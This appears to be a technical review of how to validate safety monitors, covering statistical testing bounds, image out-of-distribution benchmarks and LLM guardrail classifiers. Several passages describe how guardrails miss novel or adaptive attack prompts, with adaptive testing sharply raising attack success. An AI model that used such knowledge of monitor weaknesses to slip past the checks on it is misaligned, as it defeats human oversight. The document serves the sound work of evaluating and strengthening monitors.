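These limits are less severe for some monitors than for the systems they watch. A flight controller computes about ten outputs a second, so even a tiny failure probability per output adds up over a flight. An emergency monitor has to act only when something else has gone wrong, so its requirement can be a probability of failure per demand. Littlewood and Strigini mention British nuclear power guidance that forbids assuming a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. About 30,000 independent demands without a failure would support that figure, which is feasible if each demand takes little effort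 to generate. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the wider system with separate, redundant safety mechanisms so that no single piece of software needs ultra-high dependability.

### Using evidence from before the test

Developers have some reason to think a vehicle is safe before they put it on the road, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows how to give credit for that reason. In a Bayesian analysis, an assessor assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates before the test (the prior) and updates them with the results. When the test produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the shape of the prior, and the assessor seldom has evidence for a complete shape. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a few statements that the assessor can defend. Of all the priors consistent with those statements,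 it uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim.

In their example, the assessor is 90% confident before road testing that a vehicle's fatality rate is at most the target of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, a hundredth of the human rate. The claim to be supported with 95% confidence is that the vehicle's rate is no higher than the human rate. The least favourable prior puts 90% of the probability exactly on the target rate and the other 10% just above the human rate, where an unacceptable vehicle is hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one.

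The assessor therefore starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the vehicle is acceptable. Reaching 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the clean miles have to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. A clean run of n miles multiplies them by about e^((1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰) × n), which reaches 2.1 at 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence in the target, the odds have to grow 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles. Starting from even odds takes about 273 million miles, almost the same as in the classical calculation.

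The same method works for a miss rate. Suppose engineers are 90% confident before testing that a braking monitor misses at most one hazard in 10,000, and they want 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 100. They need to test it on 76 hazards without a miss, compared with 299 if they ignore their prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues expect the strongest prior confidence to come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, so 90% would be easier to defend for the braking rule than for the agent classifier.

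Conservative Bayesian inference also cannot support a bound below the target failure rate named in the prior, however much failure-free driving is observed, because the assessor has stated no grounds for believing the true rate is lower.

A strong prior can make a failure more damaging to a safety claim. To support a claim of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ fatalities per mile after one fatality, an analysis with a flat prior needs 1.15 billion miles, while the conservative analysis with 90% prior confidence needs 3.88 billion. The conservative analysis needs more because its prior allows a good vehicle to be almost perfect, and a fatality is very strong evidence against that.

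For the same reason, the type of failure matters. Salako and Muhammad considered a monitor that makes one error after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions. If the log records whether the error was a miss or a false alarm, the assessor needs about 10¹³ further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. If the log records only that an error occurred, the calculation gives a figure about a thousand times smaller, which is too optimistic. A good monitor might almost never make one of the two kinds of error, so a single error of that kind can greatly reduce confidence in the monitor. With a weaker prior, which allows that one kind may be practically impossible, no amount of further testing restores that confidence. Salako and Muhammad advise assessors who don't know the type to calculate the result for every possibility and use the worst.

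### When the prior rests on a simulator

Zhao and colleagues list simulation among the possible sources of prior confidence. Suppose the 90% for the braking monitor comes from a simulator that nobody has compared with real roads, and there is a 30% chance that its results don't carry over. If they don't, the assessor would have only 10% confidence in the target, so the overall prior is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66%. An assessor who uses the 90% prior reports 95% confidence after 76 clean hazards, but the correct figure is about 80%, and reaching 95% takes 230 hazards. If the simulator's results in fact don't carry over, the prior should have been 10%, and the correct figure after 76 hazards is 19%.

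More simulated runs do not fix this. If the simulator draws pedestrians with too much contrast, every run contains that error. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini observe that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubt is now whether the test equipment and the rule for judging each result are trustworthy. An assessor also must not use the same runs both to justify the prior and as test cases.

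### How testers choose the cases

Every bound so far holds only if testers draw their cases from the same distribution as the cases that will arise in operation. Littlewood and Strigini state this condition for software in general and point out that a program's reliability depends on its environment, so the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another.

Suppose a test has 300 hazards, 270 by day and 30 at night, and the monitor catches them all. The upper bound on its miss rate is 1% if real hazards have the same mix. But if half the real hazards occur at night, a monitor that never misses by day and misses 9.5% at night would miss almost 5% of hazards in operation, and it would still have a 5% chance of passing this test. Testers who know the real mix can correct for it by adding night cases, but they can't correct for a difference they haven't noticed, such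 as a type of road that no one recorded.

A set of deliberately difficult cases can still give a valid bound, as long as real cases are no harder for the monitor. Evaluators can't judge this from the cases alone, because cases that look difficult to a person may be easy for a neural network, and vice versa.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more clean miles a vehicle needs when it moves to a new environment. After 69 million clean miles in one city, an assessor who is 99% confident that the vehicle is no less safe in a second city needs about 19 million more clean miles there to make the same claim. An assessor who is 80% confident needs about 170 million, which is more than the first city required. The second city can require more because the strong prior applied only to the first, and for the second the assessor has only the weaker belief that the vehicle is no less safe there.

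Someone trying to get a harmful request past a guardrail classifier searches for inputs it misses, and keeps searching after each failure, so their prompts are not a random sample. If the classifier catches all of 3,000 randomly chosen harmful prompts, the result supports a miss rate below 0.1% for prompts from that source, but it sets no limit on how often a persistent attacker will succeed.

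## What can public image and driving datasets show about perception monitors?

Many published tests of perception monitors use public image collections because they supply thousands of labelled test cases at almost no cost. Their makers gathered the images for general research, not from the operational domain of any particular vehicle. A bound on a monitor's miss rate therefore applies to the collection, and applying it to a road requires further argument. The collections are better suited to comparing monitors and finding inputs on which monitors fail, though both uses depend on correct labels.

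### Scoring a monitor on recorded images

OpenOOD is a public test platform for monitors that look for out-of-distribution images. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that supports 40 methods. Its largest test uses ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

The test starts with a network trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million training images. The familiar test images are 45,000 other ImageNet photographs, and the unfamiliar ones come from five collections whose categories are supposed to lie outside ImageNet's 1,000. The monitor gives each image a score. The simplest monitor, maximum softmax probability (MSP), uses the network's confidence in its best guess. If the network labels an image "sea lion" with 97% confidence, the image counts as familiar, but if its best guess gets only 30%, the image is suspect. Other monitors, such as those based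 on Mahalanobis distance, measure how far the network's internal features for an image lie from those of the training images. Testers then compare the scores with the familiar and unfamiliar labels and calculate the AUROC and the error rates at a chosen threshold.

Many monitors also have settings to tune, and some earlier studies tuned them on the test images. OpenOOD instead sets aside 5,000 familiar and 1,763 unfamiliar images for tuning. Some methods also train on unfamiliar images, and version 1.5 keeps the categories of those images out of the test. In the first version, the training categories overlapped with those in the test, so a method could learn in training what it would later have to detect.

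Papers in this field often report FPR95, which has two meanings. Zhang and colleagues treat unfamiliar images as the positives, so their FPR95 is the false-alarm rate when the monitor catches 95% of unfamiliar images. Other researchers treat familiar images as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images the monitor misses when it accepts 95% of familiar ones, a 5% false-alarm rate. The second version is closer to practice because engineers can set its threshold in advance using only familiar images.

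### Results in 2025 and 2026

OpenOOD divides the unfamiliar collections into "near" and "far". For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues based this division on how difficult each collection was for the monitors, labeling the harder ones "near".

No monitor came first in all their tests. ASH modifies the network's internal activations before calculating a score. Among monitors that leave the trained network unchanged, it had the highest AUROC on ImageNet with a network called ResNet-50, at 0.78 on the near collections and 0.96 on the far ones. On the near collections for CIFAR-10, however, it scored 0.75, well below the 0.88 of plain MSP. The choice of network can matter even more. In *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), which used the same five ImageNet collections with a different network, Swin-T, ASH averaged 0.45, worse than guessing, while MSP averaged 0.82.

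Differences between new methods are often tiny by comparison. *GAFD-CC* (2025) claims state-of-the-art AUROCs of 0.750 and 0.855 on the two near collections, but the next-best method is within 0.003 on both. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) adds an extra signal to existing monitors. In one set of results, its best combination raises the monitor's average from 0.83 to 0.85 on the near collections and from 0.90 to 0.92 on the far ones. The gain is much larger for a weak monitor, whose average on the near collections rises from 0.65 to 0.78.

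Monitors can do far better on a stronger network. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 21 monitors on EVA02-L, a large network. On NINCO, one of the near collections, the best monitor had an AUROC of 0.967 and missed 16.9% of the unfamiliar images at a 5% false-alarm rate. On a collection of plant photographs, the best monitor missed only 1.2%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked the best monitor for each collection after seeing the results.

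Rozumnyi and colleagues also built a much harder collection from ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. An earlier project had relabelled all of them and left 2,597 without a category. Annotators examined these and kept 655 that clearly showed something outside the 1,000 categories, such as a Denison barb, a small fish that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. With the same network, the best monitor missed 65% of the 655 images. Models that compare images with text did better when given a list of names for things outside ImageNet. Their best miss rate was about 51% with names generated by a language model and 6% with the true names of the objects in the test. The models could therefore tell most of these objects apart, but only if somebody had named them beforehand, which is hard to do for unexpected objects.

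The 65% figure does not predict results in ordinary use, because ImageNet's human labellers had already mislabelled every image in the collection. The annotators judged that about 55% of the images showed something closely related to the category ImageNet had assigned, such as a different breed or a related species.

### Familiar objects in the unfamiliar sets

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the datasets that researchers commonly use to test how ImageNet networks handle unfamiliar images. Many of the images contained objects from ImageNet's categories. Sometimes the categories overlapped, such as "hayfield" in one dataset and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases an ImageNet object appeared incidentally, such as the zebras among the "striped" textures.

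The table sets the share of such images beside the lowest miss rate that Rozumnyi and colleagues recorded with EVA02-L.

| Collection | Images | Share with a familiar object | Lowest recorded miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 10,000 | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | 17,632 | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| Textures | 5,640 | 25.6% | 21.2% |
| SSB-hard (categories close to ImageNet's) | 49,000 | 41.6% | 33.1% |
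| Places (scenery) | about 10,000 | 59.5% | 25.3% |
| NINCO | 5,879 | none found | 16.9% |

Because some SSB-hard labels are faulty, a perfect monitor, which accepted every image with a familiar object and rejected all the others, would have a recorded miss rate of about 42%. The best real monitor scored 33%, which it can only have done by rejecting some images with familiar objects that were wrongly labelled as unfamiliar.

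The errors also favour weaker networks. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a photograph of an empty desert road with a pole, which is an ImageNet category. A strong network recognised the pole, and the test counted its confidence as a miss, while a weaker network that recognised nothing got credit for detecting an unfamiliar image. Removing mislabelled images from a collection of species photographs lowered the recorded miss rate by 25.6 percentage points for MSP and 33.2 for the Mahalanobis monitor, so the faulty labels had hidden part of the difference between the two monitors.

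NINCO was created as a replacement, and each of its 5,879 images was checked by hand. It was published with 2,715 cleaned images from eleven older collections. OpenOOD v1.5 adopted NINCO but kept SSB-hard and Textures, and papers from 2026 still average over all three. Readers can avoid this problem by looking only at the NINCO column.

The labels on the familiar images have errors too. The relabelling project left 2,597 ImageNet images without a category, but Rozumnyi and colleagues found that 962 of them did show an ImageNet object. They could not decide on another 980 and left them out.

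Even with clean labels, a monitor can take a shortcut if all the familiar images come from one source and all the unfamiliar ones from another. It can separate them by differences in cameras or image processing. Rozumnyi and colleagues raise this concern about NINCO, and their own collection avoids the problem by taking both familiar and unfamiliar images from ImageNet. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) attributes an inflated gain in detection scores to dataset identity.

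### Unexpected objects on the road

Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as familiar if it contains any familiar object, even in the background. That rule suits a test of image classification, but it would be dangerous in traffic. A monitor should react to a fallen wardrobe in the street even though three ordinary cars in the same image would make it count as familiar.

Road benchmarks label individual pixels. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a network trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, that has to label every pixel when a dog crosses the road. The network has no category for dogs, so any label it gives those pixels will be wrong. Fishyscapes tests monitors on this problem with street scenes that have foreign objects pasted in and with real photographs of small obstacles on the road. SegmentMeIfYouCan uses only real photographs, with one task for strange objects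 anywhere in the picture and another for obstacles on the road ahead. The real test photographs in the two benchmarks number in the hundreds, far fewer than in the ImageNet collections. Pasting is an easy way to make more test images, but a monitor may then respond to traces of the editing. Zhang and colleagues excluded two older classification sets from OpenOOD because visible artefacts made detection trivial.

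Pixel scores can also hide the misses that matter most. Suppose one unfamiliar obstacle close to the car covers 40,000 pixels and another further away covers 400. A monitor that finds just the first has caught 99% of the obstacle pixels but only half the obstacles. The distant one may also be the only one the car still has room to avoid. SegmentMeIfYouCan reports scores for whole objects as well as for pixels.

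Driving datasets such as nuScenes let testers measure a detector's errors directly, whether or not the scene is unusual. nuScenes consists of 1,000 drives of 20 seconds each in Boston and Singapore, with camera, lidar and radar recordings and labelled boxes around road users. Most of these road users belong to categories that a detector knows. Testers can run an object detector on the recordings, compare its output with the boxes, and see whether the monitor raised an alarm when the detector missed something. Because the data are sequences, testers can also see how long an error lasts. For a claim about drives, however, the whole set provides at most 1,000 cases.

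### Unfamiliar inputs and errors

Tests of whether a monitor detects unfamiliar inputs often stand in for tests of whether it detects errors. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), suggest that verifying a monitor of correctness "may simply" require checking that it flags artificially altered data as out-of-distribution. This is practical because engineers can produce any number of altered images and know the right answer for each, while measuring a network's accuracy on every plausible input is impossible.

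Guerin et al. tested whether the substitution works. They call an input out-of-model-scope if the monitored network gets it wrong, whether or not the input is unusual.

One of their networks classified 93.7% of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 80.4% after a moderate increase in brightness. A monitor that perfectly distinguished brightened images from originals would reject every brightened image and accept every original, including the 6.3% that the network got wrong. In a test with equal numbers of each, it would catch only about 76% of the network's errors, and about 80% of its alarms would be false because the network had classified those images correctly.

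The main experiment used three image collections as familiar data and paired each with nine sets of unfamiliar data. Three of the nine sets contained new categories, three contained images altered by brightness, blur or pixelation, and three contained adversarial images, which are deliberately changed to make a network fail. Testing two network designs on each pairing gave 54 scenarios. Because the labels show which images are unfamiliar, the researchers could simulate a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs and count how many network errors it caught. New categories are the most favourable case for the detector, since a network can't be right about a category it doesn't have. Even there, it missed more than 7% of the errors in most scenarios, all of them on familiar images. It did worse on altered and adversarial images, where it also rejected many correct predictions.

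Guerin et al. then compared six real monitors across the 54 scenarios on detecting unfamiliar inputs and on detecting errors. The monitors ranked differently on the two tests. Outside-the-Box, a monitor that checks whether an image's features fall within the range seen in training, clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out on unfamiliar inputs. For most of the monitors, the researchers used the threshold that gave the best balance of recall and precision on each test, so the comparison does not show how well the monitors would perform with a threshold chosen in advance.

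Unfamiliar images are still useful as test material. Guerin et al. recommend including them in the test and scoring the monitor by whether the network was wrong. Most of the public datasets they used already have the labels needed for this. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, adopts the same rule, and Dario and colleagues call out-of-distribution detection at best a rough proxy for model errors. Ferreira and colleagues also recommend separate tests for each expected threat, such as fog, sensor noise or new kinds of object, because a monitor may catch errors caused by one threat but miss those caused by another.

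### A monitor made of readable rules

The BDD100K study by Salvi and colleagues scored monitors by errors, and a random monitor had the highest Safety Gain on missed objects. The study's main aim, though, was to build a monitor that engineers can read. This monitor describes each image by eight properties, including weather, type of road, time of day, brightness and contrast. It groups similar images and learns a fuzzy rule for each group, one that can apply to an image to a greater or lesser degree. The rule predicts whether a standard object detector, YOLOv5, will miss an object in those conditions.

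The researchers started with 10,000 street images, removed those with undefined labels, and used 6,127 for training and 2,626 for testing. The monitor formed ten groups and linked two of them to unreliable detection. One group represented very dark images of city streets on clear nights, and the other represented one kind of overcast city street in daytime. The researchers excluded these conditions from the operational domain, which left 87% of the test images. They then compared the fuzzy monitor with a naive Bayes classifier, a decision tree, a neural network and random alarms on the remaining images.

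Converting the published scores in the same way as for the CIFAR-10 monitors gives detection and false-alarm rates. The fuzzy monitor raised an alarm on about 4% of the images in which the detector had missed an object, and on about 2.5% of the others. The decision tree raised one on 47% and 35%, respectively. According to the abstract, the fuzzy monitor increases safety more than the other monitors while keeping the system available. The figures support the availability claim but show almost no increase in safety. Salvi and colleagues attribute this to the detector already being reliable in the remaining conditions. That may be true of dangerous misses, but by the study's own figures the remaining test images contained only about ten of these, too few to rank monitors on. The explanation is less convincing for missed objects in general, which still occurred in about 40% of the images.

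The study also used the recorded images in a safety case for a car approaching a stopped car. The researchers estimated an error rate of 0.23 per image and assumed one stopped car every 500 metres. At 40 km/h and ten images a second, the car moves 1.1 metres between images, so they counted a stopped car in 0.22% of images. Multiplying that share by the error rate gives about 0.0005 dangerous misses per image, or about one every three minutes. To be cautious, they assumed that every such miss causes a crash.

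By their own analysis, a single miss would do no harm. The car's tracking software forgets a stopped car only after nine misses in a row, and a crash requires five more. If misses were independent, the chance of 14 in a row would be 0.23¹⁴, or about one in a billion. But misses of the same car in successive images are not independent, so the true crash rate lies between one every three minutes and almost none. Scoring images one at a time cannot narrow that range. Testers could narrow it with recorded sequences by counting how often the detector misses the same car in 14 successive images.

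### Finding failures and checking new releases

Recorded data can reveal specific weaknesses that an average hides. Bitterwolf and colleagues sorted NINCO into 64 categories and reported the miss rate for each. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the monitor with the best average missed 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which the network usually classified as sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which the network classified as bagels. An engineer can use such a list to consider which confusions would matter in a given use.

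The researchers also made 17 sets of simple artificial images, including plain black, white and grey ones, that any good monitor should reject. A monitor fails a set if it accepts more than 10% of the images. Three of the monitors that did well on photographs each failed several sets with at least 21 of the 26 networks. One combination of monitor and network accepted every black, white and grey image. A blocked or broken camera can produce images like these, so this failure could easily happen on the road, and 400 test images per set were enough to find it. Passing is much weaker evidence than failing, because the tests cover only the failures somebody thought of.

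The same images can serve as a regression check, which tests whether a new release has lost something the old one could do. Because both releases are tested on the same images, engineers can compare them case by case. Suppose a new release catches 60 unfamiliar images that the old one missed, but misses 40 that the old one caught. It does better on average, but the 40 lost cases may all show obstacles at night. A weakness of public images is that they may already be in a model's training data, as public prompts may be for language models.

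These uses don't require the monitor to change what happens, but a claim that it prevents accidents does. Suppose a monitor would have braked four seconds into a recorded drive. Every image after that shows the view from a car that did not brake. If the recorded car meets a cyclist at a junction six seconds later, the recording cannot show whether the braking car would have met the cyclist too, or whether another car would have hit it from behind. Any alarms after the first are also based on images that the monitored car would not have seen.

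Human drivers made the recordings in BDD100K and nuScenes, so the datasets contain only situations that human driving leads to. A learned controller that drifts towards the kerb would reach positions that no camera recorded. A company can fill that gap with logs from its own controller, but those logs, like the public recordings, continue unchanged after an alarm.

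## What can public prompt datasets show about monitors of language models?

A guardrail classifier labels a language model's prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Developers test guardrails on public collections of labelled text, much as they test perception monitors on labelled images. The text labels are harder to settle than image labels, because whether a prompt is harmful depends on a written policy as well as on the text.

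### Scoring a guardrail

Testers start with a harm policy, which lists the kinds of content the guardrail should block. They collect prompts, or pairs of prompts and responses, and label each one harmful or harmless under that policy. Then they run the guardrail on every item and count the misses and false alarms. A prompt and its response can need different labels. If someone asks for help committing fraud and the model refuses, the prompt is harmful but the response is harmless.

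Many guardrails are language models that reply with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Testers can read the reply or set a threshold on the probability that the guardrail gives to that word. Some guardrails offer a coarser setting than a threshold. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard can also answer "controversial", and its strict mode counts that answer as harmful, which reduces misses at the risk of more false alarms.

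*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 guardrails and general-purpose language models from 17 developers. Its main dataset has 1,100 harmful prompts, 100 in each of eleven categories, and 300 harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B in strict mode caught 94.9% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms on the 300 harmless ones, which supports a false-alarm rate below 1% by the zero-failure formula.

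That bound covers only prompts as plainly harmless as those in the test. To detect over-blocking, testers add harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. The public dataset XSTest has 250 safe prompts of this kind and 200 contrasting unsafe ones, according to *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026). The unsafe prompts are needed because a guardrail that never raised an alarm would get a perfect score on the safe ones.

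Results can change a lot when harmless prompts resemble attacks. In another test, Waibl and colleagues put harmless requests into wording typical of attacks. The median false-alarm rate was 50.4% for specialised detectors and 14.2% for general-purpose models told to act as classifiers. On ordinary moderation, the best systems of both types performed about equally well. An earlier benchmark from the same project, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), had found general-purpose models consistently ahead of specialised commercial products, so such rankings may not last or carry over to a different test.

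### Public prompts and new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available guardrails on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from published collections and 145 were new. The table below shows results for five of the guardrails. The last two columns are calculated from the published totals and give ranges because the study does not report how many of the ten harmless new prompts each guardrail classified correctly.

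| Guardrail | Accuracy, all prompts (95% interval) | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.3% (83.4–87.1) | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 82.8% (80.8–84.8) | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 81.0% (78.9–83.0) | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
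| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 55.5% (52.9–58.0) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 48.4% (45.9–51.0) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy also fell the most on the 145 new prompts, by 57.2 percentage points. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. The margin of error with that many prompts is about 8 points, so chance could explain Granite-Guardian's fall but not Qwen3Guard's.

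Accuracy also depends on the share of prompts that are harmless, which is about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts but only 10 of the 145 new ones. A guardrail that rarely flags anything does well on harmless prompts, so its accuracy is lower on the new set even if it is no worse at recognising harm. This explains almost all of LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point fall, since it caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set. Qwen3Guard-8B, however, caught a smaller share of the harmful prompts in the new set than in the public one.

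Young concludes that guardrails should be judged mainly on how well they generalise, ahead of overall accuracy. But a guardrail can have a small gap between its performance on public and new prompts because it is equally poor on both. The two Granite models performed about the same on new prompts, given the margin of error, while the one with the larger gap was far better on public prompts. Someone choosing between them would learn more from the two error rates on new prompts than from the size of the gap.

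The figures for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B also depend on how testers count replies with no verdict. It flagged 49.9% of all harmful prompts and passed 12.5% as safe, so it apparently gave no verdict on more than a third of them. In some cases it answered the prompt instead of classifying it. The miss rate is about 12.5% if the surrounding software blocks prompts that get no verdict, and about 50% if it lets them through. Waibl and colleagues leave replies without a verdict out of their rates, which is another reason not to compare scores across benchmarks without checking the scoring rules.

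### Contamination or a harder test?

Test data are contaminated when they are in a model's training data, so that a good score partly reflects memory. Members of a working group at MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, noted in IEEE Spectrum in 2024 that this often happens by accident. Young suggests contamination as a possible reason for the falls but says the study cannot prove it. The new prompts may instead be harder or of a different kind, and Young acknowledges that they may lean towards styles expected to succeed.

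Outsiders can seldom check directly whether a guardrail was trained on the test prompts. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, lists in-house data as all or part of the training data for every version of Llama Guard. A guardrail can also have an advantage without having seen any test prompt. WildGuard was trained on one part of a public collection whose other part is a popular test set, so that test contains the same kinds of prompts as its training data.

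The BELLS-O results make it less likely that contamination is the whole explanation. About 680 of the 1,100 harmful prompts in that test were new. The researchers wrote 300 by hand and used language models to generate and reword the other 380. Qwen3Guard-8B missed about 56 of the 1,100. Even if every miss was among the new prompts, it caught about 92% of them, compared with 29–36% in Young's study. Strict mode may account for some of the difference, but new wording alone evidently does not make this guardrail fail. BELLS-O excluded borderline prompts, so the kind of prompt probably matters more than whether it was in the guardrail's training data. Contamination could still have raised the scores on public prompts.

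To separate the two explanations, testers would need new prompts written to the same specification as the public ones. A lower score on those would suggest memorisation. If the guardrail did well on them and failed only on a new kind of prompt, it would have a blind spot that more training on the old kind might not fix. *BELLS* (Dorn, Variengien and colleagues, 2024) proposed a similar division between tests for established failures and tests for failures that are new to a safeguard. Under either explanation, the 91% figure is a poor forecast of how the guardrail would perform in a service likely to receive unfamiliar prompts.

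Another kind of leak comes from the model that writes the test prompts. In the first run of BELLS-O, a small Mistral model detected about 97% of harmful prompts and led by a wide margin. Another Mistral model, which was uncensored, had generated the 380 synthetic prompts. After the researchers used a different model to reword them, the small model's detection rate fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. Only those 380 prompts had changed, so the three-point overall fall means a fall of about nine points on them. Waibl and colleagues think the small model had picked up statistical traces of the other Mistral model's style.

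Good results across several public datasets do not establish that a monitor will catch new kinds of attack. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) found that small text classifiers could compete with much larger guardrails, even on datasets that were new to them. Public data may be broad enough for a simple classifier to learn what it needs. Or the public datasets may resemble each other, so that success on one predicts success on another but is little evidence of how a classifier would handle new kinds of attack. Young's results fit the second explanation better.

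### Disagreement about labels

Researchers often measure agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Young reports a kappa of 0.89 for the new prompts, which researchers conventionally call almost perfect agreement. Suppose two annotators each labelled 135 prompts harmful and 10 harmless. They would agree on about 87% of the prompts by chance, and a kappa of 0.89 would mean they disagreed on about two of the 145. If they had labelled half the prompts harmful, the same kappa would mean about eight disagreements. In either case, so few disagreements could not explain a fall of more than 50 points.

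Waibl and colleagues did not measure agreement between independent annotators. Two of them approved every prompt and settled their disagreements together. One of them checked 200 of the 1,000 harmful pairs in the separate set of model responses. The rate of label errors is therefore unknown. As with the mislabelled images, such errors can make even a perfect guardrail appear to miss some cases, and adding more prompts from the same source does not correct this.

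### Mismatched harm policies

Annotators can agree perfectly and still apply a different policy from the guardrail's. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes MLCommons's safety benchmark for chatbots. Under its policy, a response with medical advice is acceptable if it includes a disclaimer and a violation if it doesn't. A response may show a fictional bank robber encouraging an accomplice, but it may not encourage the user. A guardrail with a different policy could apply that policy correctly and still produce results that differ from these labels.

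*Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guardrails against 27 categories of risk based on the EU AI Act. It used the F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally. LlamaGuard 2 averaged 0.48, but its scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.82 across the categories. This spread suggests that it covers some categories but not others. LlamaGuard 3 (1B) averaged 0.50 and scored close to that in every category. This may be no better than guessing, since a classifier that flags half of all prompts at random gets 0.5 on an evenly balanced test.

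Some guardrails let the user supply a list of risk categories, so testers can give them the policy used to label the dataset. *TRACE* reports that NVIDIA's NemotronGuard accepts such a list, but Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard do not. For a guardrail with a fixed policy, a low score may mean only that the buyer needs a different product.

In BELLS-O, the product Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of disguised harmful requests but also flagged 81.9% of similarly disguised harmless ones. The benchmark labels requests by intent, so each of those flags on harmless requests counts as a false alarm. A company that wants to block anything that looks like an attack might consider many of them correct, so it should relabel the data under its own policy before comparing products.

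For a general-purpose model, the instruction that turns it into a classifier is part of the policy. Waibl and colleagues tried three instructions on the same 1,400 prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best with the shortest, at 93.9% accuracy, and fell to 86.1% with a longer one. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 74.5% with the shortest to 84.5% with either of the longer ones. Specialised guardrails can also be sensitive to the prompt template. Across seven templates in Young's study, Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy varied by one point, while the accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma-2B varied by 20.7 points. Anyone reporting a guardrail's validation results therefore has to give the exact instruction as well as the model version.

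### Hidden test sets

Some benchmarks keep their test set secret so that developers cannot train on it. AILuminate has 24,000 prompts, divided at random into a practice set and an official set of 12,000 each. MLCommons publishes a tenth of the practice set and provides the rest on request. It grades systems on the official set, which it keeps confidential. This design allows a matched comparison, which Young's study lacked. Because both sets come from the same pool, a system that does much better on the practice set has probably been tuned to it.

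AILuminate grades whole chatbots, which may include a guardrail, so a good grade does not show how much the guardrail contributed. The same approach would work for guardrails alone. The official prompts would still become less secret with use, because a company whose system is tested through its own servers receives them. MLCommons holds other prompts in reserve so it can replace some of the official ones.

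A group of language models judges whether each response violates the policy, and people check a small sample. MLCommons also withholds the identity of these models, the data used to fine-tune them and the rule that combines their verdicts. Otherwise a developer could use the same judging system as a guardrail and get a perfect score, even if its product still gave some unsafe responses.

The grade depends on the share of responses judged to be violations. MLCommons compares this share with that of a reference system, which is based on the two best-scoring models with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. The reference score is the worse of their two scores.

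| Grade | Share of violating responses | If the reference has 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference | Up to 1% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference | 1–3% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference | 3–6% |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference | 6% or more |

Every grade except Excellent is relative to the reference models, so an unchanged chatbot's grade can fall when those models improve. "Good" means about as safe as the best small open models, which may not be safe enough for a particular use.

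Errors by the judging models add uncertainty. MLCommons designed the judge to miss few violations, so it wrongly marks many acceptable responses as violations. If it did this to 0.5% of responses, a flawless chatbot could not earn a grade of Excellent. The same bias affects the reference system's results, which reduces the effect on relative grades, but Ghosh and colleagues warn that a result's error band can still span several grades.

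The prompts also represent only malicious or vulnerable users with little or basic knowledge of AI safety measures. Ghosh and colleagues expect an expert who adapts to a specific system to get many more harmful responses. In a preliminary study for the benchmark, adaptive testing raised the success rate of prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds. A fixed test set, public or secret, cannot measure the effect of this adaptation.

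The main drawback of secrecy is that fewer people can find mistakes. Researchers discovered the familiar objects in ImageNet's "unfamiliar" test sets because anyone could look at the images. With AILuminate, they can examine the 1,200 public prompts. If those are a fair sample of the official prompts and 60 of them are unrealistic, about 5% of the official prompts probably are too. Outsiders can't examine the judge this way, and it is the largest source of error that MLCommons has observed.

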